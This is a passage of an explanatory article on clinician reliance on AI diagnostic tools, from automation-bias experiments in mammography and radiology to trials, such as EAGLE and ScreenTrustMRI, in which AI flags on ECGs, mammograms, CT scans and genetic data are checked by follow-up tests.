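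Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

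| Experience | Correct rating, right suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. A reader who copied every suggestion without looking at the mammogram would have scored 70%. Only the five very experienced readers did as well as that. The inexperienced readers gave the wrong rating to about 80% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. If most of those ratings followed the suggestion, these readers accepted right and wrong advice about equally often, so looking at the mammogram did very little to help them tell the two apart.

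These figures do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. If inexperienced readers would have scored 50% on their own, wrong advice lowered their score by 30 points, but if they would have scored 30%, the drop was only 10 points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

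The readers' misplaced trust was also due in part to the ten correct suggestions at the start. A system that is right 70% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the readers had good reason to think it was better than it was.

Wrong advice can also affect where people look. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes an eye-tracking study in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Having a specialist check the image offers little protection if the AI's advice shortens that check.

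Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the clearest "normal" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false marks included normal variations in the arteries that can resemble an aneurysm. A reader who has seen many such variations can recognise one and dismiss the mark. However, each group had only three readers, so the differences may reflect those individuals as much as their experience.

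The largest of these experiments used a kind of error that could occur in a real product. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models.

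Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. If both effects held steady, AI advice would reduce clinicians' overall accuracy once more than about 20% of predictions came from a biased model (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)).

Advice in a language model's fluent sentences might mislead people more than a bare number does. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

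### When clinicians make too little of good advice

Studies that look only at wrong advice can make sensible behaviour look like a fault. In the example with 100 cases, a clinician who cannot tell right advice from wrong does best by always accepting it. That clinician would lose all 14 right answers that the AI contradicts but gain 24 others. The losses alone would look like severe automation bias, so researchers need to count both losses and gains to judge whether people rely on a system too much.

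In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists each read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The team took the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the truth. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

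Even so, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although their own probabilities moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

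The economists explain this by comparing the radiologists with someone who combines the evidence correctly. That person would start from the odds of disease after their own reading and multiply:

new odds = odds after own reading × L

Here L is how many times more common the AI's output is in ill patients than in healthy ones, comparing only patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in ill patients, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI then gives an output that is also four times as common in ill patients.

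If the AI has detected something unrelated to the shadow, L is 4 and the odds become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. If it has responded to the same shadow, its output adds nothing, so L is 1 and the correct probability is still 31%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In the example, a radiologist who made both mistakes might multiply the odds by 2 and arrive at a probability of 47%. That estimate is too low if the AI detected something the radiologist had not, and too high if it detected the same shadow.

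Counting the same evidence twice can explain why some radiologists did worse with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues show that a person whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still benefit from its predictions, though less than they could. The team calculates that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

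If we knew which radiologists benefit from AI predictions, we could give the predictions only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data on 140 radiologists from what appears to be the same experiment. They measured error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave and the true one, on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over 15 findings, the effect of AI on a radiologist's error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points, while unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

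Years of practice, chest specialisation and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict which radiologists would gain from AI advice. Yu and colleagues also combined the three in a formula, but the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, while those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

Unaided skill was no better at predicting who would benefit from AI. Measuring skill and benefit on the same cases can make them look related when they aren't. Suppose two radiologists each average seven correct cases out of ten, but one has a bad day and gets five while the other gets nine. If they read the cases again with a useless AI, both will tend to score about seven, so the AI will seem to have helped the first by two cases and harmed the second by two. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided error and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of error was associated with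 about 0.36 points of apparent benefit. When they used different cases for the two measurements, they detected no relationship.

Other studies report that beginners gain most. In the skin cancer studies that Krakowski and colleagues pooled, AI raised the sensitivity of non-dermatologists by 13 points and that of dermatologists by about 5. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found a similar pattern in several papers, although many of its experience groups contained only one reader. The findings are compatible, because a family doctor and a dermatologist differ much more in how well they diagnose skin cancer than two radiologists do in how well they read a chest X-ray. And among Tschandl and colleagues' readers, the correlation between experience and benefit was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in benefit.

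The AI's accuracy on a given case did predict benefit in Yu and colleagues' study. Its errors made radiologists less accurate on all the findings combined and on half of them individually. A hospital cannot use this accuracy to select cases in advance, because it would have to know the right answers.

### Remedies and what they change

A useful remedy helps clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but many changes to an AI system only make people more or less inclined to agree with it.

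#### Showing how confident the model is

Tschandl and colleagues found that readers changed their answer more often when the network gave its favoured diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. They mostly kept their answer if the network ranked it second or third. Readers therefore respond to displayed confidence, which helps them if the network is less confident when it is wrong, but also allowed the falsified probabilities to mislead them.

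The form of the display also mattered. Readers gained nothing from seeing only the chance that a lesion was malignant, which does not distinguish between all seven possible diagnoses. They also gained nothing from similar photographs with known diagnoses. The photographs took about 16 seconds to use, compared with about five for the probabilities, and readers looked at fewer of them as the test went on.

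Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, tried to make a standard network less overconfident by retraining it with rewards and penalties that dermatologists had set. The penalties varied with the type of mistake. When 89 dermatologists then diagnosed photographs, they were right 68.0% of the time alone, 75.3% with the standard network and 79.9% with the retrained one.

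The researchers suggest that the drop in overconfidence may explain the improvement. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when a network puts all its probability on one diagnosis and 1 bit when it splits the probability evenly between two. Median entropy for wrong diagnoses was 1.13 bits with the standard network and 1.81 bits with the retrained one.

But the retrained network was less certain about nearly everything. Its median entropy over all the photographs was 1.46 bits, compared with 0.30 for the standard network. The entropy gap between its wrong answers and all its answers was also smaller, at 0.35 bits compared with 0.83, so by this rough measure its uncertainty was a poorer warning of error.

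A simpler explanation for the dermatologists' improvement is that the network gave them better advice. On its own, the retrained network caught 79.5% of melanomas, compared with 61.4% for the standard one, and the dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma also rose, from 69.4% to 83.9%. Although they made better diagnoses, the experiment doesn't show that they became better at choosing when to follow the network, because Barata and colleagues do not report the readers' results separately for right and wrong advice.

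#### Explaining the advice

Half of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw an explanation with each prediction, an image showing what had influenced the model. Some of these images should have revealed the model's bias because they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

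The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without. The 2.3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have helped somewhat or not at all. The standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points with explanations and 2.9 without, and the confidence intervals for these gains also overlap widely. Both differences point toward clinicians being better able to tell good advice from bad, but neither is large enough to rely on.

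Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*. Their network screens for early eye disease in people with diabetes. It scores small patches of a retinal photograph separately and then averages the scores, so the highest-scoring patches are the ones that contributed most to the answer. A saliency map made afterwards does not guarantee this. On photographs that ophthalmologists had marked up, about 96% of the patches the network highlighted contained a visible sign of the disease, such as a tiny bleed.

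Six ophthalmologists, three of whom had co-written the study, then judged sets of 60 photographs. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the network was right on exactly 75%. The ophthalmologists were right on 61.1% when working alone, 75.8% with the network's answer and 78.6% when they also saw boxes around the suspicious patches. In eyes with mild disease, the hardest to recognise, the figures were 48.3%, 61.7% and 73.3%. The boxes also cut the average time per photograph from about 16 seconds to 12.

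The ophthalmologists did better with the boxes than with the network's answer alone when the network was right, and the boxes made no detectable difference when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, and it is the best evidence for a remedy in any of these experiments, but it is still thin. Six people judging 15 wrongly classified photographs make 90 judgements in each condition, too few to rule out that the boxes lowered accuracy on those photographs by 10 points or more. Practice may also have helped if they did the task with boxes last. Their overall score was only a few points above the 75% they would have reached by copying the network.

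The boxes probably worked because they led the ophthalmologists to something they could recognise, such as a tiny bleed they would otherwise have had to search for. If no specialist could see anything in the boxed patch of retina, the box would only show where the network had found its signal.

Clinicians are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists became more sensitive and more specific with AI support, but only two thought their performance had improved.

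#### Feedback and judging first

Clinicians might rely on a system more sensibly if they knew how often it had been right. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study saw examples of the AI's predictions before they started, to help them judge how much weight to give it. Its errors still misled them. But all of them had seen the examples, so they might have done worse without them.

A few examples can also mislead clinicians. Ten correct answers in a row from an AI are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as 26%. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw ten correct answers before the AI's error rate rose to 30%. Feedback has to cover many more than ten cases, and those cases have to resemble the ones clinicians will see later.

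Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice ought to help clinicians hold to their own view. Most of the skin cancer experiments cannot test this because all their participants judge first. The readers in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, who judged first, resisted wrong advice better than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, who saw the advice from the start, but the tasks and participants also differed. In one arm of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists read X-rays without the AI's predictions and then read the same X-rays with them. The team found no sign that the order of the readings affected accuracy, which is indirect evidence that judging first makes little difference.

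In a small test closer to clinical practice, Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 doctors to reconsider lesions they had examined and removed months before. The doctors saw photographs with the network's probabilities and did not know the patients were their own. They switched from removal to monitoring for seven of 45 harmless lesions, and did not become more likely to leave a cancer in place. Having first judged the lesions in person evidently did not stop the doctors from using the advice, though some of the changes may have come from having a second chance to think.

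Dratsch has proposed a further safeguard: making sure that radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, lists it alongside showing the system's confidence and teaching people how the system reasons. His team's experiment tested none of the three. Accountability could easily make radiologists more cautious about all advice, whether right or wrong.

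### When the clinician has no view of the finding

In all these experiments, people could look at the skin, the breast or the retina again and form their own opinion. Agarwal and colleagues treated radiologists' opinion as the truth, so their design excluded findings that radiologists can't see. Any conclusion about such findings therefore has to be inferred from experiments that did not test them.

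Under the formula for combining evidence, specialists who cannot see a finding have no reason to accept the AI's advice in one case and reject it in another, because the image looks the same to them whether or not the finding is present. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the clinician, who is guessing, is right in 50. If their errors are independent, the clinician is right in 10 of the AI's 20 mistakes, so choosing correctly whenever they disagree would give 90 correct cases. But the clinician cannot do this without knowing which guesses are right. A clinician who accepts the advice in a share q of the disagreements gets 50 + 30q cases right, so always accepting it gives the best achievable result, 80.

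On this view, clinicians can only base their trust in a finding they cannot see on how often findings of that kind have proved right. Explanations and displayed confidence may change how often people agree with the system, but they don't give people an independent way to check it. A displayed probability is still useful if tests have shown that it is calibrated, but those tests also measure past performance.

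Clinicians know things that are not in the image. In the invented ECG example, a flagged patient had a 25% chance of a weak heart where 4% of patients had one, and a 67% chance in a clinic where 20% did. Symptoms such as breathlessness can raise a single patient's chance in the same way. The cardiologist cannot check the flag but can still judge what it means for this patient, if the model does not already use the symptoms and is equally accurate in patients with and without them. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists benefited from seeing clinical histories, which suggests that such knowledge is useful.

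Clinicians can also recognize the kinds of cases on which the model does badly. If the model were right on 90% of ordinary recordings but only 40% of those from patients with pacemakers, and a fifth of patients had one, its overall accuracy would be 80%. A cardiologist who knew this could rely on it for the first group and send the second for an ultrasound. The cardiologist would still be relying on measured performance, but a person or another program would have to sort the cases correctly.

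Specialists may treat their own reading as evidence when it is not. A cardiologist who sees nothing wrong in a flagged recording may doubt the flag, but this doubt is unjustified if flagged recordings look just as normal in patients with weak hearts as in healthy people. If the cardiologist halves the odds of disease anyway, from 1 to 3 down to 1 to 6, the estimated chance of disease falls from 25% to 14%. If the threshold for further testing lies between those figures, the patient will miss a test they needed. Confident radiologists made a similar mistake with findings they could see, so confidence in a normal-looking image may well have the same effect.

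The contrast with visible findings is also less sharp than the argument suggests. Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers could look for themselves, but they scored no higher than they would have by copying the AI. Under Agarwal and colleagues' calculation, the AI alone would handle many visible findings. Measured performance may often be a better guide than a clinician's impression of the case, even when the clinician can see what the AI has found.

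Measuring performance for each kind of case requires many confirmed cases. If follow-up tests show that 160 of 200 flags were right, the true share of correct flags probably lies between 74% and 85%. If only 20 of those patients resemble the one in the clinic, and 16 of their flags were right, the true share for similar patients could be from 56% to 94%.

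## Trials that send an AI finding to a second test

When a model finds something no specialist can see, the most practical response is to send the patient for a follow-up test. The test can show whether that patient has the disease, and its results improve the estimate of how often the model is right. Research teams have tried this with several diseases.

Doctors also order scans without AI, so a trial has to show that the flags lead to diagnoses that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Researchers randomly assign patients, or their doctors, to an alert group or to usual care. If they also run the AI on the usual-care patients in shadow mode, with its output hidden from doctors, they can compare flagged patients whose doctors knew about the flag with flagged patients whose doctors did not.

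### Weak hearts found from ordinary ECGs

The EAGLE trial applied this design to the condition from the invented ECG example. Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, randomised 120 American primary care teams. If they had randomised patients instead, a doctor who received alerts about some patients might have started scanning more of the others too. The teams' 22,641 patients had no known heart failure and were having a routine ECG. A network estimated from each recording whether the heart was likely to be pumping weakly, meaning that its main chamber expels 50% or less of its blood at each beat. It flagged about 6% of patients.

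For each flagged patient, clinicians in the alert group received an email suggesting an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes reminders sent to clinicians who neither ordered one nor gave a reason for declining. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, the network also analyzed ECGs from the other group's patients, but those clinicians did not see the results.

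| | Usual care | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: new diagnosis of a weak heart within 90 days | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| All patients: echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Flagged patients: new diagnosis within 90 days | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Flagged patients: echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |

For every 1,000 patients, the alert group had about five more diagnoses and ten more echocardiograms, though the difference in echocardiograms could be due to chance. Flagged patients account for about three of the five extra diagnoses (6% of 1,000 patients, times 5 percentage points). Nobody received an email about the other two patients, so three is the safer estimate of what the alerts achieved.

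Among flagged patients, the alerts led to 11.5 more echocardiograms and five more diagnoses per 100 people, or one more diagnosis for every 2.3 extra scans. A painless scan with that yield is worth doing. If every diagnosis came from an echocardiogram, about 43% of the extra scans found a weak heart, compared with 38% of the scans that doctors ordered for flagged patients under usual care. The doctors' reasons for choosing which flagged patients to scan therefore seem to have added little information beyond the flag, although the figures are too rough to be sure.

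Half of the flagged patients in the alert group had no echocardiogram, so their findings remained unverified. If weak hearts were as common among them as among the patients who were scanned, about 20 of every 100 flagged patients had a weak heart that went undiagnosed, as many as were diagnosed in the trial. The true number is probably lower, because doctors may have had good reasons for declining some of the scans.

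Two later trials support the same conclusion. One randomised hospital inpatients in Taiwan (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*), and the other randomised pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined all three trials in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. New diagnoses were 36% more common with AI (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial is weaker evidence for the AI than the other two, because every woman in its AI group had an echocardiogram regardless of her ECG result.

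In EAGLE, about 39% of the flagged patients who had an echocardiogram had a weak heart, close to the 34% in Taiwan. In their review, Ahmed and colleagues give the EAGLE figure as 19.5%, which is the share of all flagged patients, including the half who had no scan. They also rate the strength of the evidence as high in the text but low in a table. The low rating is partly because the clinicians could not be blind to the alerts.

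Finding more weak hearts helps patients only if earlier treatment keeps them alive or out of hospital. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese inpatient trial could show this benefit, because neither was designed to measure it.

### Alerts about the risk of death

Another Taiwanese trial did measure deaths, but its alerts did not name a disease that a second test could confirm. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used a network that estimates from an ECG how likely a patient is to die. It warned the physician if the patient scored higher than 95% of an earlier reference population. About 10% of the emergency and ward patients scored that high.

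The trial included 15,965 patients under 39 physicians. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the researchers randomised individual patients, so a physician could receive alerts about some high-risk patients and not others. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99) overall and 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) among high-risk patients. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than those in the control group.

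Physicians can't easily check these alerts. In the control group, high-risk patients died more often of heart attacks, cancer and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), so the score evidently reflects several kinds of serious illness. Depending on the patient, an echocardiogram or a blood culture might explain the score, but a patient with normal results on both may still be in danger.

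Waiting to see what happens to flagged patients doesn't settle the question either, because treatment changes the outcome. Suppose that 15 of every 100 flagged patients would die without an alert and 10 would die with one. Of the 90 survivors, the alert saved 5 and the other 85 would have lived anyway, but their records don't show which are which. A physician who sees 90 of the 100 survive might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the alerts are useless.

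Only a comparison of whole groups can show the benefit. If the result holds up, a hospital could use the alerts without ever learning which were right, just as doctors prescribe drugs that prevent some heart attacks without knowing which patients would have had one. EAGLE, by contrast, confirmed findings in individual patients but could not show that they lived longer.

There are reasons to want a second trial before relying on this one. The confidence interval for the main result only just excludes no effect, and Lin and colleagues say they have not fully worked out how the alerts reduced deaths. The most striking figure is for deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients, which were 2.4% without the alerts and 0.2% with them. With roughly 800 such patients in each group, that is about 19 deaths against one or two. It would be surprising if a warning message prevented nine in ten cardiac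 deaths, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio is wide, from 0.01 to 0.56. Several of the researchers could also profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

### MRI after a clear mammogram

In breast screening, doctors can check an AI finding with an MRI scan and then a biopsy. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports early results from ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. AI software scored the mammograms of 59,354 women. The researchers invited women to take part if radiologists had passed their mammograms as clear but their scores were in the top 6.9%.

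The score is the average of three models' scores. The first model estimates a woman's risk of being diagnosed with breast cancer in the next five years, the second how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third how closely the image resembles mammograms that show cancer. A high score may therefore mean only that a clear mammogram is less reassuring than usual for her. MRI later found cancer in 36 women. In 16 of them, the score for risk or for hidden tumours was higher than the score for signs of cancer.

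Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 agreed to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to have an MRI. They found 36 cancers in the 559 women who had the scan, or 64 per 1,000 scans (95% confidence interval 47 to 88). The Dutch DENSE trial, which chose women for MRI by the usual criterion of very dense breasts, found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. The two trials studied different populations in different countries, so the fourfold difference is only a rough measure of what the AI adds.

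The MRI scans also led to tests on women without cancer. Radiologists recalled 95 of the 559 women, and 71 had a biopsy. The result was benign in 35 of them, or almost one benign biopsy for every cancer found.

Salim and colleagues assume that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram, so 1,000 MRI scans would cost the same as 10,000 mammograms. The MRI scans would find 64 cancers and the mammograms about 50, based on Swedish screening. The cost per cancer is therefore similar, excluding biopsies and repeat scans. Later rounds of MRI in the same women would probably find fewer cancers, because the first round picks up those that have accumulated over several years.

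Some of these cancers may also have been visible to radiologists on the mammogram. Salim and colleagues say that a few of the images show subtle suspicious signs in hindsight, and they plan to have radiologists read them again. If radiologists could find many of the cancers by rereading high-scoring mammograms, some women could avoid the MRI.

Finding these cancers earlier should help, but the 2024 results do not show how much. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers in each group over 27 months, meaning those that appear between screenings, measure more than 15 mm or have reached the lymph nodes. For now, Salim and colleagues estimate that MRI found 63% of the cancers expected by the next screening round. The 559 women represent the top 6.9% of about 8,100 women, among whom the researchers would expect 57 cancers by then, and MRI found 36. This estimate assumes that all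 36 would otherwise have been detected by the next round, but some might have taken longer and some might never have caused any trouble.

### Pancreatic cancer on scans that look normal

Pancreatic cancer is rarer, and the second test for it is less certain. Doctors often find the cancer too late to cure it, though some patients had a CT scan for another reason months or years before the diagnosis. In April 2026, researchers led by the Mayo Clinic in the United States published a test of REDMOD, a program that outlines the pancreas on a CT scan and calculates a risk score from 40 measurements, mostly of tissue texture.

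Researchers tested the AI model REDMOD on 63 scans taken 3 to 36 months before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer and on 430 scans from people without the disease, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Radiologists had originally found nothing suspicious on the 63 scans. REDMOD flagged 46 of them (a sensitivity of 73%), a median of 475 days before diagnosis. It also flagged about 81 of the 430 people without cancer (a specificity of 81.1%).

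Two radiologists who read the scans without knowing the outcome had a sensitivity of 38.9%. AuntMinnie reports that on scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, sensitivity was 23% for the radiologists and 68% for REDMOD. In some comparisons, the radiologists were less likely than REDMOD to raise a false alarm, so part of the gap may be because they used a stricter standard for calling a scan suspicious. The figures for the earliest scans also come from few patients.

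About one in eight people in the test group went on to have pancreatic cancer, and 36% of REDMOD's flags were right. In practice, the disease would be much rarer. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people, assuming that either 1% or 0.1% of them have an undetected cancer.

| | 1% have cancer | 0.1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 100 | 10 |
| Cancers flagged | 73 | 7 |
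| Cancers missed | 27 | 3 |
| People without cancer flagged | 1,871 | 1,888 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Almost the same number of people receive a flag in both groups, but one flag in 27 is right in the first and one in 260 in the second. Suppose the next test injures one person in 200. Following up every flag would injure about ten people in either group, but could find 73 cancers in the first and only seven in the second. A flagged person's chance of disease could be above the threshold for further testing in the first group and well below it in the second.

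For this reason, REDMOD's developers want to use it only on people already at raised risk. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, advises against screening people with no symptoms and no known high-risk features.

Even at 1%, the share of correct flags is not hopelessly low. About 6% of the women who had an MRI in the Swedish trial had cancer, and most people would probably regard that as worthwhile. But doctors can do more with a breast MRI than with a REDMOD flag, because the MRI often shows a lump that a radiologist can reach with a needle. REDMOD is meant for scans on which experts can find no lump even when they look again, so a surgeon or endoscopist has no obvious target.

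Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News in *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* that doctors might respond to a flag with closer surveillance, molecular imaging, or an ultrasound probe passed down the throat to take a tissue sample. But he said nobody has yet defined a standard way to resolve these flags, like the one screening programmes have for borderline mammograms. Repeating the CT scan and running REDMOD again would not resolve them, because the program gives largely consistent results on successive scans of the same person, and whatever caused a false flag the first time may well cause another.

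The Mayo Clinic has begun AI-PACED, a prospective study of people aged 50 to 85 who have developed diabetes in the past six months and score high on a separate risk scale for pancreatic cancer. Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer* lists the study as open for enrolment. Participants choose one of three groups, according to the National Cancer Institute's listing. The first group has CT scans and blood tests at the start, after six months and after a year. The second has only the blood tests, and the third is followed through medical records alone. Researchers will check everyone's records for up to three years.

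Because participants choose their own group, people with worrying symptoms or a family history might prefer the scans, which would make cancer look more common in that group. The study is also small. FindATrial's *Screening to improve early detection of pancreatic cancer in high-risk adults* lists a planned enrolment of about 100 at a single site. Even if all 100 chose the scans and 3% had cancer, three cancers would be far too few to measure REDMOD's sensitivity. But the first round would produce about 18 false flags, so the study could measure the burden on people who receive one, which is one of its stated aims.

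### Candidate diagnoses for rare diseases

In genetics, a language model can propose a diagnosis that laboratories and specialists then check. A child with a rare disease may have thousands of unusual genetic variants, and specialists often can't tell which one, if any, is responsible. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports the results of a study in which researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave a reasoning model, o3 Deep Research, the records of 376 cases that earlier analysis had left unsolved.

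For each case, the model received a list of the patient's features and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually including data from both parents. The researchers asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the evidence supporting it. At least two members of the team then reviewed each proposed explanation. It counted as a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as causing or probably causing disease, an accredited laboratory confirmed that the patient had the variant, and the clinical team told the family.

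| Group | Cases | Confirmed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 |
| All | 376 | 18 (4.8%) |

Other doctors had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11 were new. One patient had first shown muscle weakness at nine and learned the cause shortly before turning 28.

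OpenAI does not say how many candidates the experts reviewed, and the study did not measure how much work the wrong ones caused. The model was instructed to give one explanation per case. If it always did, the experts would have had 376 candidates to judge, about 21 for each confirmed diagnosis and 34 for each new one. With two reviewers per candidate, that would be at least 752 reviews. The model also gave each answer a confidence score, which the reviewers used to find the most promising candidates. In cases with a known diagnosis, these scores averaged 86 when the model was consistently right and 42 when it was wrong or gave no answer. Using the scores could save time, but reviewers who see them may look harder for reasons to accept a high-scoring answer.

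The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of the diagnoses specialists would have made by reviewing the same records again. OpenAI says that similar reanalysis projects also tend to solve less than a tenth of heavily reviewed cases. Some of the variants had been overlooked even though public databases already listed them as known causes of disease.

This case differs from the ECG and the CT scan because the model gives its evidence in words that specialists can check. In one patient with early psychosis, it inferred from a run of poor-quality readings that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although no such deletion appeared in the data it received. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. Sequencing can prove that a child has a variant, but for most candidates experts still have to judge whether the variant caused the illness.

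### When the second test finds nothing

Most flags in these studies did not lead to a diagnosis. In EAGLE, about 60% of the patients who had an echocardiogram after a flag had hearts that pumped normally. A negative second test may mean that the flag was a false alarm or that the disease is at too early a stage for the test to detect. A patient with a false alarm should hear that nothing is wrong, but one with early disease may need another test later.

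How far a negative result should reassure a patient depends on how well the second test detects disease at that stage. Let p be the chance of disease after the flag and s the share of such cases that the second test can detect. If the second test never gives a false positive, then

chance of disease after a negative second test = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Among the flagged people in the first column of the pancreas table, p is 3.8%. If the second test detects 90% of their cancers, a negative result lowers the chance to 0.4%. If it detects only 30%, the chance is still 2.7%. Doctors may know how often a test detects tumours that are causing symptoms, but the rate could be much lower for tumours that don't yet form a visible mass. Using the rate for tumours that cause symptoms would then make a negative result seem more reassuring than it is.

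#### False alarm or early warning

Researchers can find out whether a model gives early warnings by following two groups of people whose second test was negative, one flagged by the model and one not. If the flags were false alarms, both groups should develop the disease equally often, provided the groups are alike in other ways, especially age.

Suppose 1,000 flagged people and 1,000 unflagged people all have normal echocardiograms, and over the next five years 50 of the flagged group and 10 of the unflagged group develop a weak heart. The flag is useful because it identifies people with five times the risk. But 950 of the flagged people still have normal hearts after five years, so it would be wrong to tell any flagged person that they will develop the disease.

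The comparison group is needed because some flags will be correct by chance. Salim and colleagues' figures for Swedish screening imply that about seven in every 1,000 women are diagnosed with breast cancer by the end of the next round. A program that flagged women at random would therefore appear to predict about seven cancers per 1,000 flags, and more if the researchers waited longer.

The Taiwanese mortality trial offers some indirect evidence that an ECG can give early warning of heart failure. In its control group, patients with high-risk ECGs and no history of heart failure were more likely than others to develop it, after adjustment for age and sex. But Lin and colleagues did not limit this analysis to patients with a normal echocardiogram, so some may already have had an undetected weak heart.

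#### How long to keep looking

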